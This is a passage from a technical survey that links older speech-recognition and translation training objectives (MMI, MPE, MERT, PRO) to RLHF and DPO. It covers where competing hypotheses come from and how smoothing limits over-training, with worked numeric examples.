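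The justification for exaggerating the probability of bad hypotheses comes from support vector machines, classifiers that require the correct answer to win by a set margin so that small differences in new data do not overturn the decision. Their usual loss, the hinge loss, is zero once the correct answer has its margin and otherwise equals the shortfall. Heigold, Deselaers and colleagues (2008) proved in *Modified MMI/MPE* that MMI with a margin term is a smooth version of this loss, and that it approaches the hinge loss as a scaling constant on the scores grows without limit. In speech recognition they based the margin on accuracy, so that the reference must beat a bad hypothesis by more than it must beat a nearly correct one.

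In boosted MMI, the reference's target lead over each competitor is b times the difference in their accuracies. In the example, A should lead B by 0.5 and C by 1.5. Its actual lead over B is log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, which is just enough. Its lead over C is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, which is 0.58 too small, so training lowers C's score more than B's.

The same analysis applies to MPE and shows how it differs from the hinge loss. With the hinge loss, the penalty for an utterance keeps growing as the reference falls further behind, so one bad utterance can dominate training. Under MPE, the penalty can never exceed the number of errors in the utterance. Heigold and colleagues preferred this bounded penalty because it is closer to how people judge a recogniser. They also suggested that the weak language model Cambridge used during training had acted as a rough margin. Weakening the language model removes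 some of the reference's advantage, so the acoustic model has to favour the reference by more.

In the original version, researchers had to tune the margin by hand. Saon and Povey made it part of the objective, with a reward for a larger margin and a penalty for utterances that fall short of it. The same margin gave the lowest word error rate for 50 hours of English news and 1,400 hours of Arabic news, and margins in a fairly wide range around it did nearly as well. On one English test set, the error rate was 25.3% with likelihood training, 22.2% with MMI, 21.9% with MPE and 21.2% with the margin.

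McDermott, Watanabe and Nakamura (2009), in *Margin-Space Integration of MPE Loss*, proved that the MPE objective is the derivative of margin-based MMI with respect to the size of the margin. In the example, as b increases from zero, the boosted objective starts to rise at a rate of 3.1, which is the expected accuracy. On recorded university lectures, the error rate was 32.8% for plain MMI and 31.1% for both MPE and MMI with a margin. The result for MMI with a margin is slightly optimistic because it is the best of six margins on the test recordings themselves. McDermott and colleagues also tried objectives between MPE and margin-based MMI and found no clear benefit.

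### MERT and the error surface

All the objectives so far have gradients because they replace the system's actual choice with an average over hypotheses. MERT, which Och (2003) introduced in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, leaves the choice as it is. The score of a candidate translation is a weighted sum of features:

s(y) = w · f(y)

Here f(y) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The loss is the best metric score any selection of candidates could reach, minus the metric score of the candidates the weights select.

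A tiny change in w usually does not change any sentence's top candidate, so the metric stays the same and the gradient is zero. At a few points, a different candidate ranks first and the metric jumps. Gradient methods are useless on such a surface, but it can be mapped exactly along a line. *Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) gives an example with two French sentences, three candidates for each, and two features. The table fixes the first weight at −2 and calls the second v.

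| Source sentence | Candidate | Score | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| il ne va pas | he goes not | −4 + 4v | 0.28 |
| il ne va pas | he does not go | −6 + 8v | 0.42 |
| il ne va pas | she not go | −12 + v | 0.12 |
| je ne vais pas | I go not | 6 − 3v | 0.15 |
| je ne vais pas | we do not go | −2 − 5v | 0.18 |
| je ne vais pas | I do not go | 10 − 3v | 0.34 |

Each candidate's score is a straight line in v, so the top-scoring candidate for a sentence can change only where two lines cross. This happens at v = −2.67 and v = 0.5 for the first sentence, and at v = −6 for the second. The total metric score is 0.30 below −6, 0.46 between −6 and −2.67, 0.62 between −2.67 and 0.5, and 0.76 above 0.5. MERT picks a value in the best interval and moves on to another weight. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes the procedure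 as computing the exact error surface for each feature, combining it over all sentences, and picking the best values.

The example adds up sentence scores for simplicity, but MERT does not require this. It needs only the metric score of the selected translations in each interval, so unlike the gradient methods described here, it can optimise BLEU over the whole tuning set, including the brevity penalty.

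### Minimum risk training as expected reward

Macherey notes that a raw error count is hard to optimize with gradients because it depends on which hypothesis scores highest, changes in jumps, and has many local optima. Averaging the error over many hypotheses, instead of counting it only for the top one, removes the first two obstacles. MPE averages over a lattice. For neural translation, Shen and colleagues averaged over a sample instead, because a network's score for each word depends on all the words before it, which a compact lattice cannot represent.

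Let S be a set of translations sampled from the network, with the reference added. Minimum risk training renormalises the probabilities within the sample:

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, with the sum over S only

The objective is to minimise Σ Q(y) × Δ(y), where Δ(y) is the loss of translation y. Shen and colleagues used a sentence-level version of BLEU with a minus sign as the loss. If we call that BLEU score a reward r(y), minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising

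Σ Q(y) × r(y)

which is the expected reward over a renormalised sample. The gradient on log P(y) is α × Q(y) × [r(y) − mean]. This is the MPE gradient with sentence-level BLEU in place of phone accuracy and a sample in place of a lattice. It does not require the derivative of the reward, so any way of scoring a whole sentence will do, including a reward model.

The constant α controls how heavily Q weights the most likely translations. In the example with A, B and C, the expected accuracy is 3.1 with α = 1 and 3.90 with α = 5, close to the top hypothesis's score of 4. As α grows without limit, the average approaches the score of the top candidate in the sample. Minimum risk training, which has smooth gradients, therefore approaches MERT, which counts the top candidate's errors exactly.

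The formula includes only translations in the sample S. If S contains only A and C, their renormalised probabilities are 0.71 and 0.29. Their gradients are +0.61 and −0.61, and B's gradient is zero. The objective also stays the same if A and C both become ten times less likely, because Q depends only on the ratio between their probabilities.

### PRO and the pairwise loss

MERT has nothing left to correct once the best available candidate for each sentence ranks first. In the French example, this happens at v = 1, where the loss is zero. But the model still scores "I go not" at 3 and "we do not go" at −7, even though the metric rates "we do not go" slightly higher. Hopkins and May hoped that weights that rank all the candidates well would work better on new sentences than weights that only get the top one right. PRO therefore learns from pairs of candidates, though it discards pairs whose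 metric scores are as close as these.

Call the better candidate of a pair y⁺ and the worse one y⁻. PRO wants s(y⁺) to exceed s(y⁻). Since both scores are weighted sums, this means that w · [f(y⁺) − f(y⁻)] should be positive. That is an ordinary classification problem: the input is the difference between two feature lists, the label indicates which candidate is better, and any software that fits a linear classifier can find w. The exact loss depends on the classifier. Hopkins and May used MegaM, a program for logistic regression, which minimises

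−log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. The gradient is σ(s(y⁻) − s(y⁺)) on the better candidate and minus the same amount on the worse one. It is close to 1 when the pair is badly misordered, 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and close to 0 when the better candidate is far ahead. For A and C in the running example, the odds are 2.5 to 1, so the gradients are +0.29 on A and −0.29 on C. B is not in the pair and has a gradient of zero.

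Unlike MERT, PRO needs a metric score for each sentence, so Hopkins and May labelled the pairs with a sentence-level approximation of BLEU and used real BLEU only to evaluate the finished systems. But PRO can tune many more weights. On artificial data where the true weights were known, PRO recovered them almost perfectly with anything from 10 to 1,000 features, while MERT rapidly lost the ability to do so as the number of features grew. On real translation with the standard 15 to 19 features, the two methods performed about equally well.

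RLHF trains its reward model with exactly this loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences then means minimising −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Unlike PRO, RLHF computes the score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, and its labels come from people instead of BLEU.

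### RLHF's objective and the step to DPO

Once it has a reward model, RLHF maximises

Σ P(y) × r(y) − β × Σ P(y) × log [ P(y) / P₀(y) ]

where P₀ is the starting model. The first sum is the expected reward, as in minimum risk training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and β sets its price. The usual implementation folds the penalty into the reward:

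R(y) = r(y) − β × log [ P(y) / P₀(y) ]

The gradient on s(y) is then P(y) × [R(y) − mean], the same as the MPE gradient. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty has no effect. If the rewards equal the accuracies in the example, the initial RLHF gradients are +0.45, −0.03 and −0.42, as in MPE.

The penalty does change where training ends. An unpenalised expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the single best output. With the penalty, the best possible model is

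P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 2, the example ends at 0.69 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.06 for C. Boosted MMI uses the same expression with the opposite sign in the exponent: it multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(−acc(y)/2) to make a denominator full of errors, while RLHF multiplies the starting model's by exp(+r(y)/2) to define the model it wants.

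Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from that solution. They began by solving it for the reward:

r(y) = β × log [ P*(y) / P₀(y) ] + β × log Z

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is out of the question. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of P*, gives the DPO loss:

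−log σ( β × log [P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β × log [P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)] )

DPO's loss is the same function of two scores as PRO's loss with a logistic classifier, but the scores differ. PRO's score is the weighted sum w · f(y), while DPO's is β × log [P(y)/P₀(y)], the scaled log-probability ratio to the starting model. Because only the weights can change in PRO, its problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local optimum. DPO adjusts a whole network and has no such guarantee.

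DPO's score also starts at zero for every answer, because the model begins as a copy of P₀. The initial gradients are therefore +β/2 on y⁺ and −β/2 on y⁻ for every pair, whether or not the starting model ranked it correctly. With a plain logistic loss, the gradient magnitude for A and C starts at 0.29, or at 0.71 if their probabilities are swapped, whereas with DPO it starts at β/2 in both cases. One can read DPO as a logistic loss with a margin for each pair, in which the model must prefer y⁺ by more than the starting model did.

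After that first step, the gradient shrinks as the model learns to order the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because the language model could degenerate without it. The gradient shrinks slowly when β is small. If β = 0.1, the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ must grow by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, before the gradient falls to half its initial size. For A and C, that means going from 2.5 to 1 to almost 150,000 to 1.

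Other preference methods also have counterparts in the older work. SLiC-HF, one of the methods Liu and colleagues describe, applies a hinge loss to the log-probabilities of the two answers and adds a likelihood term on a good answer. Preference Ranking Optimization, also abbreviated PRO, takes a full ranking of several answers and raises the best one relative to all the rest, then the second best relative to those below it, and so on. Apart from its adjustments for length and for the gaps between rewards, its first step is MMI on a short list.

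### Why the nearly correct hypothesis fares so differently

The table shows the push on each hypothesis at the start of training, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Objective | A (reference, accuracy 4) | B (accuracy 3) | C (accuracy 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, old acoustic model | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MMI | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Minimum classification error, ρ = ½ | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
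| Expected accuracy (MPE) | +0.45 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Boosted MMI, b = 0.5 | +0.74 | −0.26 | −0.47 |
| Logistic loss on the pair A, C | +0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |
| DPO on the pair A, C | +β/2 | 0 | −β/2 |

All the objectives raise A, and all but likelihood training lower C, but their effects on B differ. MMI lowers B more than C because it treats B simply as wrong and B is the more probable of the two. Minimum classification error also lowers B more than C, but less strongly. Neither formula includes a measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

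MPE barely changes B because B's accuracy of 3 is just below the average of 3.1. The sign of B's gradient depends on that average, which shifts with the probabilities of the hypotheses. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average would be 2.5 and the gradient on B would be +0.15. MPE would therefore raise B in a weak model and lower it in a stronger one. Boosted MMI always lowers B, since the reference is the only hypothesis in its numerator, but it lowers B less than C.

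In the pairwise losses, B's gradient is zero because B wasn't compared with anything, regardless of its quality. If the pair had been B and C, training would have pushed B up as the preferred answer, and the loss would have had no information about the better answer, A. B can still move despite its zero gradient. The hypotheses share the parameters of one network, so raising A and lowering C will usually move B as well, and no term in the loss controls the direction.

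## Where the wrong answers used in training come from

A sequence-level objective compares the correct output with its competitors, but there are far too many to list. With the 27,000-word vocabulary that Povey and Woodland used for telephone speech, there are about 2 × 10^44 possible ten-word transcripts, nearly all of them gibberish. Each method therefore trains against a small selection of competitors, and the selection can matter more than the objective's formula. In *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks on 309 hours of telephone speech. Sequence-level training lowered one network's word error rate by 2% with competitors from one source and by 13% with competitors from another.

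### Lattices from the starting model

Speech researchers usually took the wrong answers from one set of lattices, which they made with the starting model and reused in every round. The software rescored the stored paths with the current model each round, so their probabilities changed. Once training had made one wrong path unlikely, it pushed down less on that path, and the other wrong paths received a larger share of the push. But the set of paths never changed, so if the model began to make a mistake that the starting model had not made, the lattice had no path for it and no term in the objective lowered its score.

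Lattices were also sparse from the beginning. According to *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, even the largest practical ones include only about 3% of a model's hidden Markov states. The same chapter reports Su and colleagues' results with lattices from different models. Before sequence-level training, the first network had a word error rate of 16.2%, and the refined network, which had extra cross-entropy training on more accurate state labels, had 15.6%.

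| Network at the start | Source of the lattices | WER after sequence-level training |
|---|---|---|
| First network | Older Gaussian system | 15.8% |
| First network | First network | 14.1% |
| Refined network | First network | 13.7% |
| Refined network | Refined network | 13.5% |

Each network gained 2.1 points when trained with its own lattices. The first network's gain was 1.7 points smaller with lattices from the Gaussian system, while the refined network's was only 0.2 points smaller with lattices from its immediate predecessor. The first network probably lost more because a Gaussian system and a neural network confuse different words, so training mostly targeted mistakes that the network rarely made. The Gaussian system may also have supplied the timing of the correct transcript, in which case the wrong answers do not account for the whole loss.

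If a model's own mistakes are the useful ones, collecting them again as the model changes should help. Veselý and colleagues tried this with 110 hours of speech. Generating new lattices after the first pass through the data gave a small gain, and doing so again after the second pass gave none. The textbook chapter, however, recommends new lattices after every pass, but it gives no figures. A small benefit is unsurprising, because sequence-level training starts from a well-trained network and takes small steps, so the network's likely mistakes after one pass are mostly the ones it made before.

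Lattice-free MMI avoids the problem of outdated lattices, because its shared graph covers every sequence of speech sounds that a simple language model allows. Word lattices were still of some use, since Povey and colleagues cut the word error rate by about a further 2.5% (relative) by finishing with the older, lattice-based sMBR training.

### Weak language models and scaled acoustic scores

A recogniser needs a good language model, but in training a good language model removes many of the competitors that the acoustic model could learn from. Suppose a speaker says "portable phone" and the acoustic model scores "portable foam" slightly higher. A language model that uses neighbouring words makes "portable foam" so improbable that it hardly counts as a competitor, and training does little to separate the two sounds. A unigram language model uses only how common each word is. "Foam" is rarer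 than "phone", but it remains a competitor, so the acoustic model has to learn the difference.

For this reason Povey and Woodland used unigram probabilities in training, even though the finished recogniser used a stronger language model. They built the lattices with a bigram model, which takes account of the previous word, and then replaced its probabilities with unigram ones. Veselý and colleagues used unigram probabilities in training and also built the lattices with a unigram model, which lets in more unlikely word sequences.

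Scaling the acoustic scores had a similar purpose. Recognisers had long offset the overconfidence of hidden Markov models by multiplying the language model's log-probabilities by a constant such as 15. Dividing the acoustic log-probabilities by 15 instead leaves the ranking of hypotheses unchanged but affects training very differently.

If one hypothesis leads another by 30 on the acoustic score and trails it by 1 on the language score, multiplying the language score by 15 gives it a lead of 30 − 15 = 15, or odds of about 3.3 million to one. Dividing the acoustic score by 15 instead gives it a lead of 2 − 1 = 1, or odds of 2.7 to one. The same hypothesis wins in both cases, but the runner-up's probability rises from almost nothing to 27%. Since MMI lowers each wrong hypothesis in proportion to its probability, only the second method gives the runner-up much weight in training.

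With both changes, MMI lowered the error rate of the twelve-Gaussian model on newspaper text from 9.63% to 9.10%. With a bigram language model and unscaled acoustic scores, MMI lowered it only to 9.42%. More than half of the gain therefore depended on strengthening the competing transcriptions, as did the whole gain for the most complex telephone-speech models.

Admitting more competitors helps only up to a point. Povey and Woodland also tested frame discrimination, a method in which every hidden Markov state competes at every moment, whether or not the states could form words. After training on 68 hours of speech, the error rate on a telephone test set was 46.0% for likelihood training, 44.8% for frame discrimination and 43.9% for MMI. Frame discrimination therefore achieved more than half of MMI's gain, even with very crude competitors. But it also trains the model against sequences of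 sounds that the pronunciation dictionary would have ruled out anyway.

### MERT's growing pool

Translation researchers had to generate candidates repeatedly, because MERT often began with arbitrary weights. The n-best lists from such weights may contain few good translations and few of the mistakes that better weights would produce. In each round, the system translates the tuning sentences and adds the n best candidates for each one to a pool. MERT then finds the weights that select the best candidates from the pool, and the next round uses those weights. The process stops when a round produces no new candidates.

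MERT has to keep the old candidates, because weights tuned only on the new ones could fix the latest mistakes and bring back earlier ones. Och and colleagues give overfitting to the candidate set as a main reason for enlarging the pool, since weights that do very well on the stored candidates can still lead the search to bad translations outside the pool.

The learning curve in *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models* (Chiang, 2012) fits this account. With MERT's weights, BLEU on separate development data was 10.6 after one round and 31.6 after two, and it eventually reached 42.1. The loop can also fail completely. When Hopkins and May gave MERT hundreds or thousands of features, it produced poor weights, which led to poor lists, and BLEU stayed near zero in every round.

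Och and colleagues reduced MERT's dependence on repeated lists by running it on lattices, which hold several orders of magnitude more candidates. They proved that along any line through the space of weights, the number of different top-scoring translations cannot exceed the number of arcs in the lattice. The search can therefore consider every stored translation without listing them all. Lattice MERT needed fewer rounds than MERT on lists and gave moderately better BLEU scores.

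One set of lattices was nearly enough in speech recognition, while MERT needed repeated rounds of new candidate translations. This is probably because the speech networks changed gradually, whereas a single MERT search can change a weight drastically and bring a whole new class of translations to the top.

### PRO's sampler

PRO uses the same growing pool but has to choose pairs from it. Hopkins and May stored 1,500 candidates per sentence in each round. Even one round gives over 1.1 million pairs per sentence, or more than a billion for a tuning set of one or two thousand sentences.

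For each source sentence, the sampler draws 5,000 pairs at random. It discards every pair whose scores differ by less than 0.05 on BLEU+1, a version of BLEU that adds one to some of the counts so that short sentences do not automatically score zero. From the rest, it keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. The largest tuning set has 1,994 sentences, so it gives at most 99,700 pairs per round.

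Hopkins and May favoured wide gaps because they mainly wanted the system to prefer good translations to bad ones, not to make fine distinctions. A small difference in sentence-level BLEU is also weak evidence that one translation is better. However, they found these settings by trial and error on a single Urdu–English system. They reported similar results with only 100 draws per sentence and a gentler filter that was more likely to keep pairs with wider gaps. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps was therefore probably not essential.

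They also limited how much the system changed between rounds. The new weights were 10% the classifier's latest weights and 90% the previous ones, so each list came from a system similar to the last. In five repetitions of one experiment, the final test scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 BLEU with PRO and 0.13 with MERT.

### When the system cannot produce the reference

Training also needs a right answer to push towards. In speech recognition this is rarely a problem, since a recogniser can output almost any transcript made of words in its dictionary. But a phrase-based translation system can only combine phrase pairs it has stored, and often no combination yields the human translation.

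*An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2006) compared three choices of target translation for French–English training. The method raised the weights of features in the target and lowered those of features in the system's own output. "Bold" updating used the reference translation as the target and skipped the sentence if the system could not produce it. "Local" updating used the candidate with the highest BLEU in the n-best list. A hybrid used the reference when the system could produce it and the highest-BLEU candidate otherwise. The table gives BLEU on development data.

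| Target | Phrases stay in order | Neighbouring phrases may swap |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Local | 34.6 | 34.7 |
| Hybrid | 34.5 | 33.6 |

Bold updating could use only 1,296 of the 5,000 training sentences when phrases stayed in order, and 1,601 when they could swap. A shortage of examples does not explain its poor results, because the hybrid used every sentence and still did badly when phrases could swap. Bold updating also reached about 80 BLEU on the training data, compared with 40 for local updating, so it had learned to reproduce the references but not to translate new sentences better.

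An Arabic sentence in Chiang's paper shows how this can happen. The reference is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat", but the Arabic is structured more like "a piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel', blocked his throat". Suppose the system has two bad rules, one that translates the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel" and one that translates the Arabic for "pretzel" as "became lodged in". Together they produce the exact reference, so training towards it strengthens both. The more literal translation would be a better target, even though it has a lower BLEU score. Later researchers disputed how general the problem is, because exact references did help training that allowed for errors in the decoder's search.

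Local updating avoids most bad rules by considering only translations that the model already rates highly. But its behaviour depends on the length of the list. As the list grows, the candidate with the highest BLEU is more likely to be one that the system reached through bad rules. Chiang instead made the trade-off explicit. If s(y) is the model's score for a translation and B(y) is a score based on BLEU, then

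hope = the translation with the highest s(y) + B(y)

fear = the translation with the highest s(y) − B(y)

Training raises the score of the hope translation relative to that of the fear translation, and the required margin grows with the difference in quality between them. The following numbers are invented to show how the two translations are chosen.

| Translation | s(y) | B(y) | s(y) + B(y) | s(y) − B(y) |
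|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, reached through bad rules | 2 | 9 | 11 | −7 |
| Good literal translation | 7 | 7 | **14** | 0 |
| System's current output | 9 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Fluent mistranslation | 8 | 1 | 9 | **7** |
| Gibberish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The hope translation is the good literal one, and the fear translation is the fluent mistake. Gibberish has the lowest quality, but the system won't produce it, so training against it would help little.

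Chiang searched for the hope and fear translations in the decoder's full set of candidates, because even a 100-best list covered very little of it. Giving BLEU more weight when choosing the hope translation improved the early results but lowered the final ones. Chiang took this as evidence that the translation with the highest BLEU is generally the wrong target. It is hard to say how much the hope and fear targets contributed to overall quality. With 13 features, Chiang's method scored 44.9 BLEU on the test set and MERT scored 45.2. Adding thousands of features raised the method's score to 45.9, and changes to the learning algorithm and to how processors shared their work raised it to 47.6.

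### Preference pairs from other models and from the model itself

Developers of language models face the same choice when they collect pairs of answers. Off-policy pairs come from an older or different model, as the Gaussian lattices did. Pairs generated once by the starting model are on-policy at the first step but become off-policy as training changes the model, as happens with ordinary lattices. In iterative training, the updated model generates new answers between rounds, much as MERT adds new translations to its pool. Fully on-policy training uses new answers for every update, as RLHF normally does and as minimum risk training did with its samples.

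Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues compared preference pairs from several systems with pairs from the model itself in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024). They started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a language model adapted for translation, and used more than 20,000 source sentences in ten language directions. They trained it with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which removes the starting model's probabilities from DPO's pairwise loss and adds a likelihood term on the preferred translation.

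In the multi-system version, each source sentence had three candidate translations, from the model, GPT-4 and a human. The team used xCOMET-QE, a learned metric that needs no reference, to choose the best and worst. In the single-system version, the model generated 50 translations of each sentence, and the team chose one better and one worse than the model's normal output. The table gives xCOMET-QE scores before the slash and chrF scores after it. chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference.

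| Source of the pairs | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 87.80 / 58.53 | 91.91 / 49.49 |
| Model, GPT-4 and human | 89.95 / 59.83 | 92.75 / 47.69 |
| Model and GPT-4 | 89.91 / 60.59 | 92.44 / 50.67 |
| Human translation always preferred | 81.95 / 48.75 | 86.97 / 39.81 |
| Model only | 89.35 / 59.52 | 92.69 / 49.02 |
| Model only, with adjusted quality | 89.58 / 59.65 | 92.87 / 49.11 |

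Pairs from other systems did far better here than the Gaussian lattices had done in speech. In speech, the transcript supplied the right answer, so the Gaussian system mainly contributed mistakes. In translation, GPT-4 also supplied better translations to learn from, and without it the multi-system score for translation into English fell from 89.95 to 88.81. Using a different model's answers can therefore help if that model is stronger, even if its mistakes are less relevant.

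The human translations caused problems, as references had in phrase-based systems. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it can in principle produce any translation, but a human translation may be very unlike its usual output. When the human translation was always the preferred answer, CPO left the model worse than before on every metric in the table. Ordinary likelihood training on the preferred translations from the same dataset raised xCOMET-QE slightly in both translation directions, so the human text was not simply bad. One possible explanation is that human and machine answers differ in many ways besides quality, and the pairwise loss rewards the model for exaggerating any of these differences. Two answers from the same model are alike in most of these other ways, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

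Generating all the candidates with one model also let the team control their quality. They built nine sets of pairs and got the best result when the preferred translations scored about 105% of the model's normal quality and the rejected ones about 90%. The average test score was 91.3 for this set and between 90.4 and 91.1 for the other eight. Using rejected translations of very low quality was one of the things that hurt results. Chiang's hope and fear translations follow a similar principle, since both had to score well under the model.

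All these scores come from automatic metrics, and xCOMET-QE was also used to select the training pairs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not generate new pairs as the model changed, so their results do not show how quickly a model's own answers become outdated. The older work suggests this depends on how far training moves the model. A short run that stays close to the starting model may lose little by reusing that model's answers, while a longer run may need new ones, as MERT did.

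New answers are harder to evaluate in preference tuning, however. A speech researcher can generate new lattices and score every path against the existing transcript without more human judgements. In preference tuning, developers can't tell from a preference between two old answers which of two new ones is better, so they must pay people for more comparisons or rely on a reward model. The reward model learned from earlier answers, and its judgements may become less reliable as new answers differ more from those.

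## Over-training and the pull back towards the likelihood model

In 2002 Povey and Woodland trained a recogniser on 68 hours of telephone speech with minimum phone error (MPE) training. Training raised the MPE criterion, an estimate of the proportion of speech sounds the model gets right on the training data, from 0.66 to 0.80, but it also raised the word error rate (WER) on new speech from 46.6% to 50.7%.

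They then repeated the training with I-smoothing, which adds likelihood statistics to every update. The table shows the results for several values of the smoothing strength τ.

| Training | MPE criterion | Training WER, stored lattices | Training WER, full recognition | Test WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.66 | 41.8% | 26.3% | 46.6% |
| MPE, τ = 0 | 0.80 | 28.5% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
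| MPE, τ = 25 | 0.81 | 26.2% | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| MPE, τ = 50 | 0.79 | 27.9% | 20.6% | 43.1% |
| MPE, τ = 100 | 0.77 | 29.9% | 21.6% | 43.3% |

The criterion is almost the same for τ = 0 and τ = 50, but the test error rates are 7.6 points apart, so monitoring the criterion alone would not have revealed this gap.

The two columns of training errors, measured on about two hours of the training recordings, suggest what went wrong. For the first, the model chose among the hypotheses in the stored lattices, using the same weak unigram language model as MPE training. For the second, it recognised the same recordings from scratch with a bigram language model. Unsmoothed MPE cut the first error rate by almost a third but the second by less than a point. Much of what the model had learned therefore worked only against the competing hypotheses used in training, even on the training recordings. Maximum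 mutual information (MMI) training was more robust and, without smoothing, lowered the full-recognition error rate on the training recordings to 18.6% and the test error rate to 44.3%.

A shortage of data per parameter probably contributed. The recogniser had about 74,000 Gaussians, and 68 hours of speech provide an average of about 330 slices of sound for each. MPE also gives most slices a weight well below one, because it counts only differences in accuracy between hypotheses. A rare Gaussian might have had only a few effective observations.

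### Early stopping and interpolation

The easiest remedy for over-training is to stop training early. In their 2001 experiments with MMI and 68 hours of speech, Povey and Woodland lowered the error rate on the smaller of two test sets from 46.0% to 43.7% in two rounds. It then rose to 43.9% after four rounds and 44.2% after eight. On the larger test set, it was 44.3% after both four and eight rounds. MMI therefore over-trained slowly, and they normally stopped at the fourth round.

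Early stopping ends training for all parameters at the same round. But a Gaussian with few observations may over-train in the first round, while one with thousands may still benefit from training in the fifth.

Povey and Woodland also tried mixing the two objectives, with a share x for MMI and the rest for likelihood. This is easy to implement. The MMI gradient is the numerator statistics minus the denominator statistics, and the likelihood gradient is the numerator alone, so the mixture is

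x × (numerator − denominator) + (1 − x) × numerator = numerator − x × denominator

The software only has to multiply the denominator by x. In the running example, where hypotheses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, pure MMI gives gradients of +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20. With x = 0.7, they become +0.65, −0.21 and −0.14. These no longer add up to zero, because the likelihood term raises the score of the reference, A, without lowering the scores of B and C.

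After eight rounds, a 70% share of MMI gave error rates of 43.6% and 44.2% on the two test sets, compared with 44.2% and 44.3% for pure MMI. A 50% share gave 43.9% and 44.9%. The average distance of the parameters from the likelihood-trained model grew roughly in proportion to the MMI share, so interpolation offered a simple way to control how far training went. The gain in accuracy was small, and a year later Povey and Woodland wrote that interpolation helped prevent over-training but had not lowered error rates on their large training sets.

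### I-smoothing

Interpolation applies the same mixture to every Gaussian, however much data it has. I-smoothing instead adds a fixed number of imaginary observations, τ, to each Gaussian's statistics, which matters most where real observations are scarce. For MMI, the update for a Gaussian's mean is

new mean = (S_num − S_den + D × m_old + τ × m_ML) / (N_num − N_den + D + τ)

N_num and N_den are the numbers of slices that the correct transcript and the competitors assign to the Gaussian, and S_num and S_den are the sums of the measurements in those slices. m_old is the current mean, and m_ML is the likelihood estimate, which is the average measurement in the slices from the correct transcript. The constant D controls the step size. Povey and Woodland usually set it to one or two times N_den, or higher if a variance would otherwise become negative.

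The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect. The slices from the correct transcript average 1.0. The competitors supply 80% as many slices, and theirs average 0.5. The current mean is 1.0, and D is twice N_den.

| Slices from the correct transcript | New mean, τ = 0 | New mean, τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

Without smoothing, a Gaussian with ten observations moves as far as one with a thousand. With τ = 100, the Gaussian with ten observations barely moves, while the one with a thousand moves almost as far as before.

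Both D and τ limit the movement in a single round, but only τ changes where training ends. Once the mean stops moving, m_old equals the new mean and D cancels out of the equation. If the statistics in the middle row stayed the same from round to round, the mean would eventually reach 3.0 without smoothing and 1.33 with τ = 100, whatever the value of D.

In *MMI-MAP and MPE-MAP for Acoustic Model Adaptation*, Povey, Gales and colleagues interpreted this procedure in Bayesian terms. Adding τ observations is equivalent to a prior belief that each Gaussian lies near its likelihood estimate, which the discriminative statistics have to outweigh. The software recomputes that estimate from the correct transcripts in every round, so I-smoothing does not tie the model to a frozen copy of itself.

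The centre of the prior matters as well as its strength. Povey, Gales and colleagues adapted a news recogniser to male and female speakers separately. Even likelihood estimates are unreliable when there is little adaptation speech, so the researchers centred the prior on a combination of the old model and the new data. This lowered the error rate from 15.0% to 14.5%, while MPE with ordinary I-smoothing on each group's speech gave 14.8%.

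MPE did not work without smoothing, whereas smoothing improved MMI only modestly. It lowered MMI's test error rate from 44.3% to 43.8% with 68 hours of speech and from 41.8% to 41.4% with 265 hours. These gains may not come entirely from smoothing, because the runs also used different step sizes.

Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training*, tried smoothing towards the previous round's values instead of the likelihood estimates. In the formula, m_old replaces m_ML, so τ adds to D. This still slows rare Gaussians the most, but it doesn't pull them back towards the likelihood estimates, so over many rounds the model can drift as far as it would without smoothing.

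### Frame smoothing and the 2016 regularisers

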